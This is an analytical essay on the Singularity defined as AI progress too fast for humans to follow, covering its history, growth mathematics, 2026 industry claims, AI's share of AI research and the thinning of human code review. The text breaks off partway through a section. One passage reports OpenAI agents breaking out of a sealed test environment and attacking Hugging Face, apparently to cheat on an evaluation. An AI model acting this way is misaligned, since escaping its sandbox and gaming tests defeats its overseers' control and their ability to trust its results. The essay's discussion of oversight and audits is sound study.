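# The Singularity as AI progress too fast for humans to follow, and the claim that its solutions would look like magic

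## What the definition says and where it comes from

The technological singularity, usually just "the Singularity", is a hypothesised point after which machine intelligence changes the world in ways people can no longer follow or foresee. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and writers have since given it several conflicting definitions. One that was common in 2026 is roughly that the Singularity is the point at which an artificial general intelligence iterates faster than people can follow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, unlike a program that can only play chess or only translate.

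People who define the Singularity as AI progress too fast for humans to follow often add that the AI's solutions would look like magic to us, because its intelligence would be so far above ours. Getting from a definition about speed to this claim about understanding takes several more assumptions.

The wording does not seem to come from a single author. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defines the Singularity as an inflection point at which humankind can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Fair Observer, an online magazine, describes AI surpassing human intelligence and then improving itself faster than humans can "understand or control". The Silicon Valley leaders in Kahn (2026), *Welcome to the singularity*, see it as a turning point when AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. Keeping up, understanding and controlling are separate abilities.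 A factory owner can switch off a machine he does not understand, and a chess player can spend an afternoon working out a game that was too fast to follow live. Unlike the other two definitions, the one in Kahn is about the speed of AI-driven change in general, and does not require AI itself to be improving.

The essay *What about the Singularity?* connects progress too fast for humans to follow with the claim about magic. It describes an AI of human-level intelligence that runs at electronic speed over a weekend, makes intellectual progress and builds a community of similar creatures to talk to. By the end of the weekend, the AI is "somewhere unimaginable to us", and a few sentences later the essay cites Arthur C. Clarke's line about advanced technology and magic. Because the AI starts out no cleverer than a person, everything unimaginable about it comes from its speed and its community.

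### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a well-defined value. A simple example is $1/x$. As $x$ shrinks towards 0, the value grows without limit, and at 0 it is undefined.

Applied to growth, this gives the word a strict meaning that most talk of the Singularity does not meet. Let $I$ stand for the level of machine intelligence (supposing one number could measure it), and suppose it improves at a rate proportional to its level, so that $dI/dt = kI$ for some constant $k$. The solution is $I(t) = I_0 e^{kt}$, which doubles at fixed intervals for ever. Tran, in *The Singularity*, points out that this is fast but not singular, since the function has a finite value at every finite time. For a true singularity the rate has to grow more than proportionally. If it grows with the square of the level, $dI/dt = kI^2$, then

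$$I(t) = \frac{I_0}{1 - kI_0t}$$

and the value blows up at $t = 1/(kI_0)$. Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real machine reaches infinity, of course, so the most one could conclude is that the equation stops describing the machine at some time before that date.

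Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where gravity is so strong that the equations for the curvature of spacetime no longer make sense. The newsletter Telling the Future calls it the physical equivalent of dividing by zero. The centre is surrounded by the event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape from within, so nobody outside can see what happens inside. Writers on AI have used "singularity" for both the breakdown of a theory and the blocked view, though these are different problems. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did so in *Omni* magazine in 1983. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reprints the passage, in which he foresaw a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole", after which the world would pass "far beyond our understanding".

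### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest text in the line is Ulam's *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memorial essay about his friend, one of the leading mathematicians of the century. Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to care less for abstract science, then mentions a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. This passage is Ulam's summary of the conversation, without quotation marks, and it does not mention thinking machines. Later writers tend to print it as von Neumann's own statement; Transpolitica introduces a trimmed version with "Here's what he said".

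The same memoir also includes a less famous remark, in which von Neumann lamented that no one person could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. In one sense, then, mathematics had already grown beyond what any one mathematician could follow, without any help from machines.

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In the passage, which Vinge (1993) quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Good reasons that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good's machine is close to what writers now call a superintelligence, an intellect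 that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The process he describes is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the AI that carries out the next round.

Good's argument is tighter than it first looks, but only because it sets a very high bar. A machine that far surpasses everyone at everything surpasses machine designers by definition. An AGI under the 2026 definition only matches people, and a machine as good as its designers would not necessarily set off an explosion, since the designers' own ability has not set one off. An AGI would add speed and numbers, but how much difference those would make is an open question. Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He said it would be the last invention we need make only if it were docile enough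 "to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people often leave out. That assumes a superintelligence could tell us something we could use.

Vinge's 1993 essay, first given as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, defines the Singularity as a point at which we have to discard our old models and "a new reality rules". The cause is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. When such minds drive progress, it will be faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge compares this with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run the simulations much faster again. He takes von Neumann to have meant ordinary technical progress, and insists that superhuman intelligence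 is the essence of the Singularity.

Vinge had four routes to the Singularity in mind: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", interfaces that tie people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. An article from the University of Sydney credits him with defining it as the point when machine intelligence exceeds ours and starts improving itself so fast that humans can no longer predict or control the result. The article treats this as the term's precise meaning. This is a fair summary, but Vinge's own definition was looser and did not require AI.

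Ray Kurzweil, an American futurist, made the word popular with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. In the passage that Transpolitica quotes, he describes the Singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this to the exponential growth of technology as a whole. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans and computers to have essentially merged around 2045. People who had merged with the machines might be able to follow their solutions, in which case the solutions would look like magic only to people who had not merged.

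### Three schools, and the two that the definition joins

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, sorted these ideas into three schools in a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, which holds that technology feeds on itself and moves along smooth curves, so people can forecast with some precision when an advance will come. Yudkowsky used the name "event horizon" for Vinge's idea that we cannot predict the future once minds smarter than ours exist, because we would have to be that smart ourselves to know what they would do. The third school, the intelligence explosion, is based on Good's loop, in which a mind improves the technology that makes minds and the improved mind does the same again.

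Yudkowsky complained that people mix these ideas together. He thought the mild versions support one another but the strong versions conflict. If technology follows smooth curves that anyone can extend, the future is predictable and progress makes no sudden leap. People still mix the ideas. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as a break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict, a few paragraphs after giving Kurzweil's prediction that it will come in 2045, sixteen years after human-level AI.

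In practice, one can believe in Good's loop without having an opinion about Kurzweil's curves. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, makes the case for an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) will continue, or that faster computers necessarily mean faster thought.

The 2026 definition takes "iterates" from the intelligence explosion and "faster than people can follow" from the event horizon. It hardly draws on accelerating change in the wider world. Either half could happen without the other. An AI could take five years over each round of self-improvement, which would give people time to study every version. Or someone could build a superintelligence that never improved, and people might still be unable to predict what it would do. The word "faster" connects the two halves by making the speed of self-improvement the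 reason people can't follow. Vinge instead thought people would be unable to follow because the new minds would be smarter than us, whatever their speed.

### What is it that iterates?

"Iterates" can mean two things here. The AI may be improving itself, so that each round produces a better AI, or it may be trying solutions to a problem, so that each round produces a better solution but doesn't change the AI. Vinge's essay includes both meanings in one paragraph, which describes the creation of more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales and "what if" simulations run at much higher speeds.

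Suppose a fixed system tries a hundred thousand bridge designs overnight and picks the best one. Nobody followed the search, but engineers can study the chosen design for as long as they like, and the system will be no harder to understand the next day. A system that improves itself keeps changing, so by the time people work out how one version works, they may be three versions behind. Trial and error on an outside problem therefore gives much weaker support to the idea of a growing gap between AI progress and human understanding. Telling the Future reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. That claim is about a solution, and it does not depend on whether the model had any part in improving itself.

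The two meanings overlap when the problem is how to build a better AI. The University of Sydney article objects that today's systems cannot make themselves smarter, because the network behind a large language model (the kind of AI that produces text, such as ChatGPT) does not change after training. That is true of a single network in use, but Good's loop can still run if one network does work that goes into the next. Telling the Future cites a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that its own models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026. That work contributes to the next round, though writing most of the code is not the same as doing most of the research.

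### The declarations of 2026

Several heads of technology companies announced in 2026 that the Singularity had arrived. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast in July, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X in reply to a post about recent advances. Fair Observer reports that he posted much the same in January and called 2026 the year of the Singularity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, placing humanity at the "foothills of the singularity" in May, according to The Week.

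None of these remarks contains a definition. The Week explains Altman's announcement by saying that humankind can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement, but that explanation is the magazine's own. Altman's earlier essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), if anything suggests that people can keep up. Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises it as saying that the transformation unfolds gradually while each new capability becomes routine. People who get used to each advance are keeping up with it, at least in the sense of living with it.

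Stripe, a payments company, used the word in another sense. In an August letter to shareholders, quoted in *The silicon god delusion*, its leaders wrote that they had decided to date the beginning of the Singularity to January 1st. They called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked", and based the date on a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new firms. This use of the term refers to accelerating change and does not involve superintelligence. TechSpot (2026) drily suggested that Stripe must have another definition in mind.

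Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that as far as he knows none of the executives has said what he means by "singularity", and that nobody else had asked. He then considers several possible meanings. He argues that technology has not accelerated beyond human control, because we can still shut it off, and that people have not merged with AI. He also does not think we have lost the ability to look ahead. To assess Good's ultraintelligence, he uses ten tasks from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier, which an AI as good as the best humans should manage. By his count, current systems can do at most two.

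His complaint about the missing definition seems right, given the remarks above, but the rest of his argument is less complete. The count of ten tasks is his own, and it measures whether AI has reached a certain level, not how fast it is progressing. More importantly, he never addresses the definition based on pace. Being able to shut a system off is a form of control, but people can shut off a system they have given up trying to follow.

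The same goes for the event that set off much of the July debate. OpenAI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity because the models were still pursuing a task that humans had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Marcus likewise calls it a drill that a human launched. Both are arguing about autonomy. The break-in does little to settle whether anybody could keep pace with the models' improvement.

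The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that we would notice crossing into the Singularity. According to The Week, he compares it to falling into a black hole, where someone who crosses the event horizon is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, yet everything seems the same as before. If the Singularity is defined by the pace of progress, it should be easier to notice than this comparison suggests, because researchers who study AI systems ought to be able to tell if they are falling further behind with each release.

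### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the way from the definition to the magic claim has five steps. The definition itself needs only the first two.

1. An AGI works in cycles of improvement. One cycle, or iteration, consists of proposing a change, testing it and building on the result. What the AI improves may be itself or a solution to some problem, and the later premises are much easier to defend if it is itself.

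2. The cycles become shorter than the time people need to study them. This is Vinge's "still-shorter time scale" set against a human clock, and it is a matter of fact that measurements of AI research can bear on. It fails if each cycle has to wait for something slow, such as a new chip factory or a long experiment.

3. The lead becomes a gap in ability, and not only in speed. Vinge saw that this needs an argument of its own. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 5* presses the point from the other side. Take 100,000 first-rate human minds, join them together and run them a hundred times faster. The author would happily call the result a hyperhuman intellect, but it would understand nothing, in principle, that those humans could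 not have understood "given enough centuries".

4. People cannot understand solutions from across that gap. The premise has to mean more than that they have not got round to it yet. It has to hold for people who have the finished solution in front of them, plenty of time, and an AI that is willing to explain. Good's docile machine, which tells us how to control it, is at least a hint that some things would get across.

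5. What works but people cannot understand appears to them as magic. Here a lot hangs on who "people" are, since hardly anyone who owns a telephone could say how it works, and hardly anyone takes it for sorcery.

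## What it means to improve faster than people can follow

The first two premises are that an AGI improves in cycles, and that these cycles become shorter than the time people need to study them. That time depends on how closely people want to follow. One new version a month is far too fast for someone who wants to understand each version in depth, but quite slow for someone who only wants to know that it has come out.

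### Four levels of following

People can follow an AI's work at four levels.

- They know that something changed, for instance that a new version is out.
- They have checked the change, by testing or reading it, and established that it does what it should.
- They understand the change, so they can explain why it works and when it would fail.
- They can predict the next change, or at least how big an improvement it will be.

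Each level is usually harder than the one above it, but people can lose one and keep another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model is given code that trains a small AI and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is a poor guide to the speed of real training. A person can confirm the result by timing the new code and running the checks, without reading the code. An engineer who does read it may see exactly why each trick works, even though she would never have guessed it beforehand.

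People can also predict progress without understanding it. According to Anthropic, the length of the software tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take people, has been doubling about every four months. Anyone can extend that trend to next spring without knowing any of the changes that will produce the next doubling. Following a change also requires knowing that it happened, so an engineer who isn't told about a change isn't following it, even if she could easily understand it.

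There are parts of AI research that people have never understood well. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose something like an oral exam in which AI researchers would explain their work to independent auditors without an AI's help. The auditors would expect a thorough understanding of the design and the code, and good familiarity with the results, but they wouldn't expect researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the industry in general can. People didn't lose their understanding of those causes because AI research sped up, so not understanding them shouldn't count as evidence that people are falling behind.

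For every important aspect of a piece of work, the proposal also requires at least one of the people responsible to understand it, but no single person has to understand all of the work. This seems a sensible standard for "people" in the definition too. If one person had to understand everything, mathematics had already grown beyond what people could follow in von Neumann's day.

### Falling behind with and without acceleration

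Suppose a new version of an AI comes out every 2 months, and a team of reviewers needs 3 months to study each one. The first version comes out in month 2, and the team finishes reviewing it in month 5. By month 12, six versions are out and the team has reviewed three. The reviewers fall further behind every year, even though the AI improves at a steady pace.

Suppose instead that the first cycle takes 12 months and each later cycle takes half as long as the last. The versions appear in months 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and so on. At first the reviewers have time to spare. They start to fall behind at the fourth version, which comes out while they are still reviewing the third.

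| Version | Steady pace: released (month) | Steady pace: review finished (month) | Halving cycles: released (month) | Halving cycles: review finished (month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 22.5 | 27 |
| 5 | 10 | 17 | 23.25 | 30 |
| 6 | 12 | 20 | 23.625 | 33 |

The release dates on the halving schedule converge on month 24, because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 24. The tenth cycle takes about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. If the halving continued forever, infinitely many versions would be released by month 24, and no number of reviewers could keep up.

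On the steady schedule, a modest effort is enough to keep up. If a second team starts work in month 12, the queue is gone by month 18, when version 9 goes into review on the day it comes out. Even a single team can stay nearly up to date if it always picks the newest version. It then skips every third version and finishes each review within four months of the release. This only works if the team can study version 4 without having studied version 3, which is plausible for a finished product but less so for a long chain of small changes to the same code.

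More reviewers would also be enough on the halving schedule if the cycles eventually stopped shrinking. If the shortest cycle were about three weeks (the 0.75 months of version 5), four teams could keep up. If it were one day, it would take about ninety teams, which is still fewer people than large companies employ.

### What the growth equations assume

These examples count versions and ignore how good each one is. The growth equations from the previous section track how good the AI is and ignore how many versions it took to get there. In general form, the two kinds of growth are

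$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = kI^{1+\epsilon} \quad (\epsilon > 0).$$

The first is exponential growth. The second has the solution

$$I(t) = \frac{I_0}{\left(1 - \epsilon k I_0^{\epsilon}\, t\right)^{1/\epsilon}},$$

which goes to infinity at $t = 1/(\epsilon k I_0^{\epsilon})$. Squaring the level, as in the earlier example, is the case $\epsilon = 1$, but any $\epsilon$ above 0 will do. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, all the others together fit into the following fourteen.

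Exponential growth assumes that an AI twice as intelligent improves twice as much in the next month. For growth to diverge, it has to improve more than twice as much, and this has to hold at every level of intelligence. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 2.14 instead of 2. Nobody can measure machine intelligence precisely enough to tell these two factors apart, yet a forecast of a singularity could depend on which one is right.

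Both equations also assume that every improvement takes effect immediately, without waiting for the next version. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, shows that the possibility of a singularity depends on this assumption. If an AI improves in separate cycles and each cycle takes at least some minimum time, then only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. The AI's ability can grow far faster than any exponential, but it will still be finite on that date. Ability becomes infinite in a finite time only if the cycle times add up to a finite total, as they do on the halving schedule, and ability grows without limit. If the cycle times shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount of ability each cycle is enough. Cycles of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, with the $n$th taking $12/n$ months, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity.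 Reviewers who need 3 months per version would still fall behind from the fifth version on.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI may be able to redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but he estimates that designing a better way to train the model takes months and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fast cycles affect only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects their gains to run out soon unless the slow parts improve too. He finds it plausible that progress would start out exponential at human speed, become faster than exponential while the cycles shorten, become exponential again at a much higher rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

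None of this mathematics accounts for how quickly people can review new versions. Reviewers fall behind when versions arrive faster than they can finish reviews. This can happen under exponential growth, slower growth, or no growth at all if a company keeps releasing versions that are no better than the last. Progress can therefore be too fast to follow without being close to a mathematical singularity, although such a singularity would certainly be too fast to follow.

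### How much AI work AI did in 2026

Anthropic has published more than most companies about AI's part in building AI. In May 2026 it could attribute 80 per cent of newly merged lines of code to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

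The company also rates how much of its research and development Claude does. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work as of August 2026, and at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent. Anthropic's September post put the share Claude led in February at under 1 per cent, and noted that the company had used its own models to make the ratings. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all of this without understanding the output. People outside the company therefore could not tell from the share, even if it reached 100 per cent, whether anyone inside was following the work.

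These figures also don't measure how much faster AI itself is improving. Somebody still has to choose which experiments are worth running, and Anthropic says that people are still better at this. In one comparison, Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in a wrong direction. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's idea better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

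### Whether the loop feeds itself

People disagree about whether AI is now improving itself partly because they define "recursive self-improvement" differently. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use the term whenever AI helps at all with building better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves with no human help. By the first definition, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years.

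In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would still speed up if nobody added any more researchers, chips or data. They call such a speed-up a self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, so that it contributes more to the search.

Suppose, for illustration, that making algorithms 1 per cent better directly raises the rate of improvement by 0.4 per cent. It also makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of added capability raises the rate by 0.6 per cent. The effect through capability is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and adding the direct effect gives a total of 0.7. Because the total is below 1, growth gradually slows unless somebody adds people or chips. If AI became twice as useful for research, the effect through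 capability would double to 0.6 and the total would be 1, which gives exponential growth. A total above 1 gives self-sustaining acceleration. This total is the exponent in the growth equations, where it appeared as 1 or $1+\epsilon$.

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents came out. At that rate, research productivity would slightly more than double over ten points, but it would have to quadruple to meet the threshold.

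So by this estimate the loop did not sustain itself, though the authors think it has been getting stronger. I wouldn't rely heavily on either number, because the estimate depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's note calls the calibration very loose and a first draft. Ord also cautions more generally that an exponent measured over a few years can't show whether growth will explode later, because the exponent may change as AI improves.

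The result has limited bearing on premise 2. Companies are adding researchers and chips, so AI can keep improving quickly even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. On the steady schedule, reviewers fell behind without any loop.

### What happened to review at one company

The best evidence on how well people keep up comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is added. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

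The average active developer's output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they began using AI and adjusted for company-wide changes. Their main estimate was that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The new pull requests were larger than the old ones, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit the target.

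Since more people were also contributing, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. Some work got slower, but instead of letting a queue build up as in the examples above, the company mostly stopped asking people to review everything. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share that received any written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

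The company still knew about every change because each pull request was recorded. Machines had taken over most of the checking. Reviewers' understanding is harder to observe, but a reviewer who approves twice as many changes without comment has probably not understood twice as much code.

He and colleagues take two findings as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. These measures would miss slower damage, however, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company is also a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, so its gain in output is probably larger than most firms would see.

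*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests written by a person together with an AI get no explicit review before project members close them. It also found that, contrary to what one might expect, such changes went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members.

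AI companies may be further along. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, writes that they have no real choice but to have a second copy of the Astra model read what the first produced, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. These are two people's remarks, not measurements, but they fit Bodkin and colleagues' argument that the sheer volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything experts can't understand.

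In 2026, software at an ordinary company was already, in a literal sense, changing faster than people followed it. This did not involve AGI, and nobody there seems to have called it the Singularity.

### What could slow the cycle down

One objection to premise 2 is that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies of AI algorithms also suggest that past improvements alone do not make the next ones come faster. This is why they reject Good's "unquestionable" explosion. AI might still overcome the problem, because it can add research effort much faster than universities can train researchers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that when the research effort AI can supply reaches the human total, it would keep growing at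 least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. The estimate assumes current trends continue that far.

Diminishing returns would make each version a smaller improvement, which is a good argument against unbounded growth. But smaller improvements can come out just as often. A company that finds only minor gains can still release one every 2 months, and people still have to review each one.

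Some parts of the cycle may also take a fixed amount of time. Training a large model takes a while, however clever its designers are, and building a new chip factory takes longer. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a cycle takes 10 months: 8 for coding and analysis, and 2 for a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the coding and analysis 10 times as fast, the cycle takes 2.8 months, and even if AI makes them instantaneous, the cycle still takes 2 months.

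This rules out the later part of the halving schedule, when new versions arrive every few minutes. But reviewers who need 3 months would still fall behind if a cycle can't go below 2 months, just as they did on the steady 2-month schedule. Slow experiments help people keep up only if they take longer than the reviews. Forethought expects this to vary by field. Mathematics and computer science could speed up a lot, since an AI can make progress there by reasoning or simulation, whereas particle physics and drug development have to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

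One reply to this objection is that AI could help researchers get the same information from fewer or shorter experiments. Another is that a company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips. In its note, METR considers the possible bottlenecks (data, chips for training, chips for running the models, experiments) and doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. A long and rapid acceleration therefore remains possible, though this doesn't show that it is likely.

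The objection I find most interesting is that human review is part of the cycle. If people must review each version before work on the next begins, the AI can't get ahead of them. On the steady schedule, each cycle would then take 5 months, 2 for building and 3 for review. On the halving schedule, only two versions would exist by month 24, both reviewed, and the cycles would keep shrinking towards 3 months without reaching it. Anthropic reports something similar, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck as engineers produced more code.

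People can remove this brake whenever they like, and competition gives them a reason to. A company that waits for its reviewers takes 5 months to finish a version that a less careful competitor finishes in 2. The company that He and colleagues studied let AI do much of the reviewing, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically. This isn't necessarily reckless, since AI reviewers do find real problems. Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that led to past incidents on its website. But the estimate doesn't cover bugs that engineers catch and the AI would miss.

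Bodkin and colleagues want companies to remain able to stop development without having to review everything. Their auditors would pick a sample of research projects and question the people responsible. If those people couldn't explain the work, development would stop until they could. The sample can be small. If people fail to understand a quarter of all projects, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only one in twenty, the same chance requires 90 audits. Companies could use these audits to check whether their staff still understand the research, and the threat of an audit may push staff to try harder, but people would still have to read the work.

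### Time and more reviewers

One simple way to tell why people have fallen behind is to stop the AI and see whether they catch up. On the steady schedule, if the AI stops after version 6 in month 12, the reviewers finish in month 20. On the halving schedule, if it stops after version 6, a little before month 24, they finish in month 33. In both cases people were behind because of a backlog, which they could clear with more time or more reviewers.

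Adding reviewers doesn't always help, because a decision that one person or one government has to take can't be divided among them the way a large body of code can. Forethought imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. He would need more time, which extra advisers could not give him. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

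A backlog can do plenty of harm while it lasts. If reviewers find a serious flaw in version 4 after version 9 has gone into use, it may be too late to do much about it, and a company that never stops its machine may never catch up. But this harm comes from reviewing the designs too late, and it would be just as bad if the designs were ordinary. People would remain unable to understand a solution after the machine stopped only if there were some version they could not finish reviewing however long they had, and shortening the cycle does not produce such a version.

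## What the intelligence gap is supposed to be

If the AI had only a head start, people could eventually finish reviewing any version of it. Premise 3 claims that this lead turns into an intelligence gap, a difference in ability that would explain why people could not understand what the AI does. The term "intelligence gap" combines at least three differences, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

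- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a great many smaller minds, which together far outperform any group that exists today.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, compares the forms of superintelligence to the ways bakers can improve, which are working faster, producing more cakes or making better ones. The guide doubts that the collective form is really separate, since extra minds seem mostly to help get results sooner or get better ones. The magic claim depends on whether each kind of lead would leave people slow to understand the AI's solutions or unable to understand them at all.

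### A mind that is only faster

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints Bostrom's simplest example, a simulated human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the simulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at that speed a subjective year passes in about 31 seconds.

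Nobody knows how large a speed-up is realistic. The reading guide repeats Bostrom's figure that electronic components are ten million times as fast as neurons, but a neuron does more than switch on and off. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that a chip could probably imitate a neuron's decision to fire with no more than about a thousand transistor switches in a row, which would reduce the speed-up to 10,000. Scientists have not agreed on the number of switches. In *What about the Singularity?*, Benjamin Kuipers puts electronic speeds at one million to 100 million times ours, but notes that the brain does far more things at once than any one computer, which would offset some of that advantage.

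| Speed-up | One subjective year takes | Subjective time from Friday noon to 9 a.m. on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 79 years |
| 1 million | 31.5 seconds | 7,900 years |
| 100 million | 0.3 seconds | 790,000 years |

By definition, a speed superintelligence has only thoughts that a human mind could have, so a person could follow each step it takes. But each day's ideas build on the previous day's. Someone who wants to understand the latest result may have to learn thousands of years of earlier work first.

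Learning is much quicker than discovering. Students learn in a year or two what mathematicians took centuries to work out. If people could learn a hundred years of the AI's research in one year, they would need 79 years to catch up with one weekend of the millionfold speed-up, which is longer than a working life. If they could learn a thousand years of it in one year, they would need eight. At either rate, people would be slow to understand the research rather than unable to, but at the lower rate nobody would live long enough for that difference to matter.

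### A great many minds

To illustrate the collective form, Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

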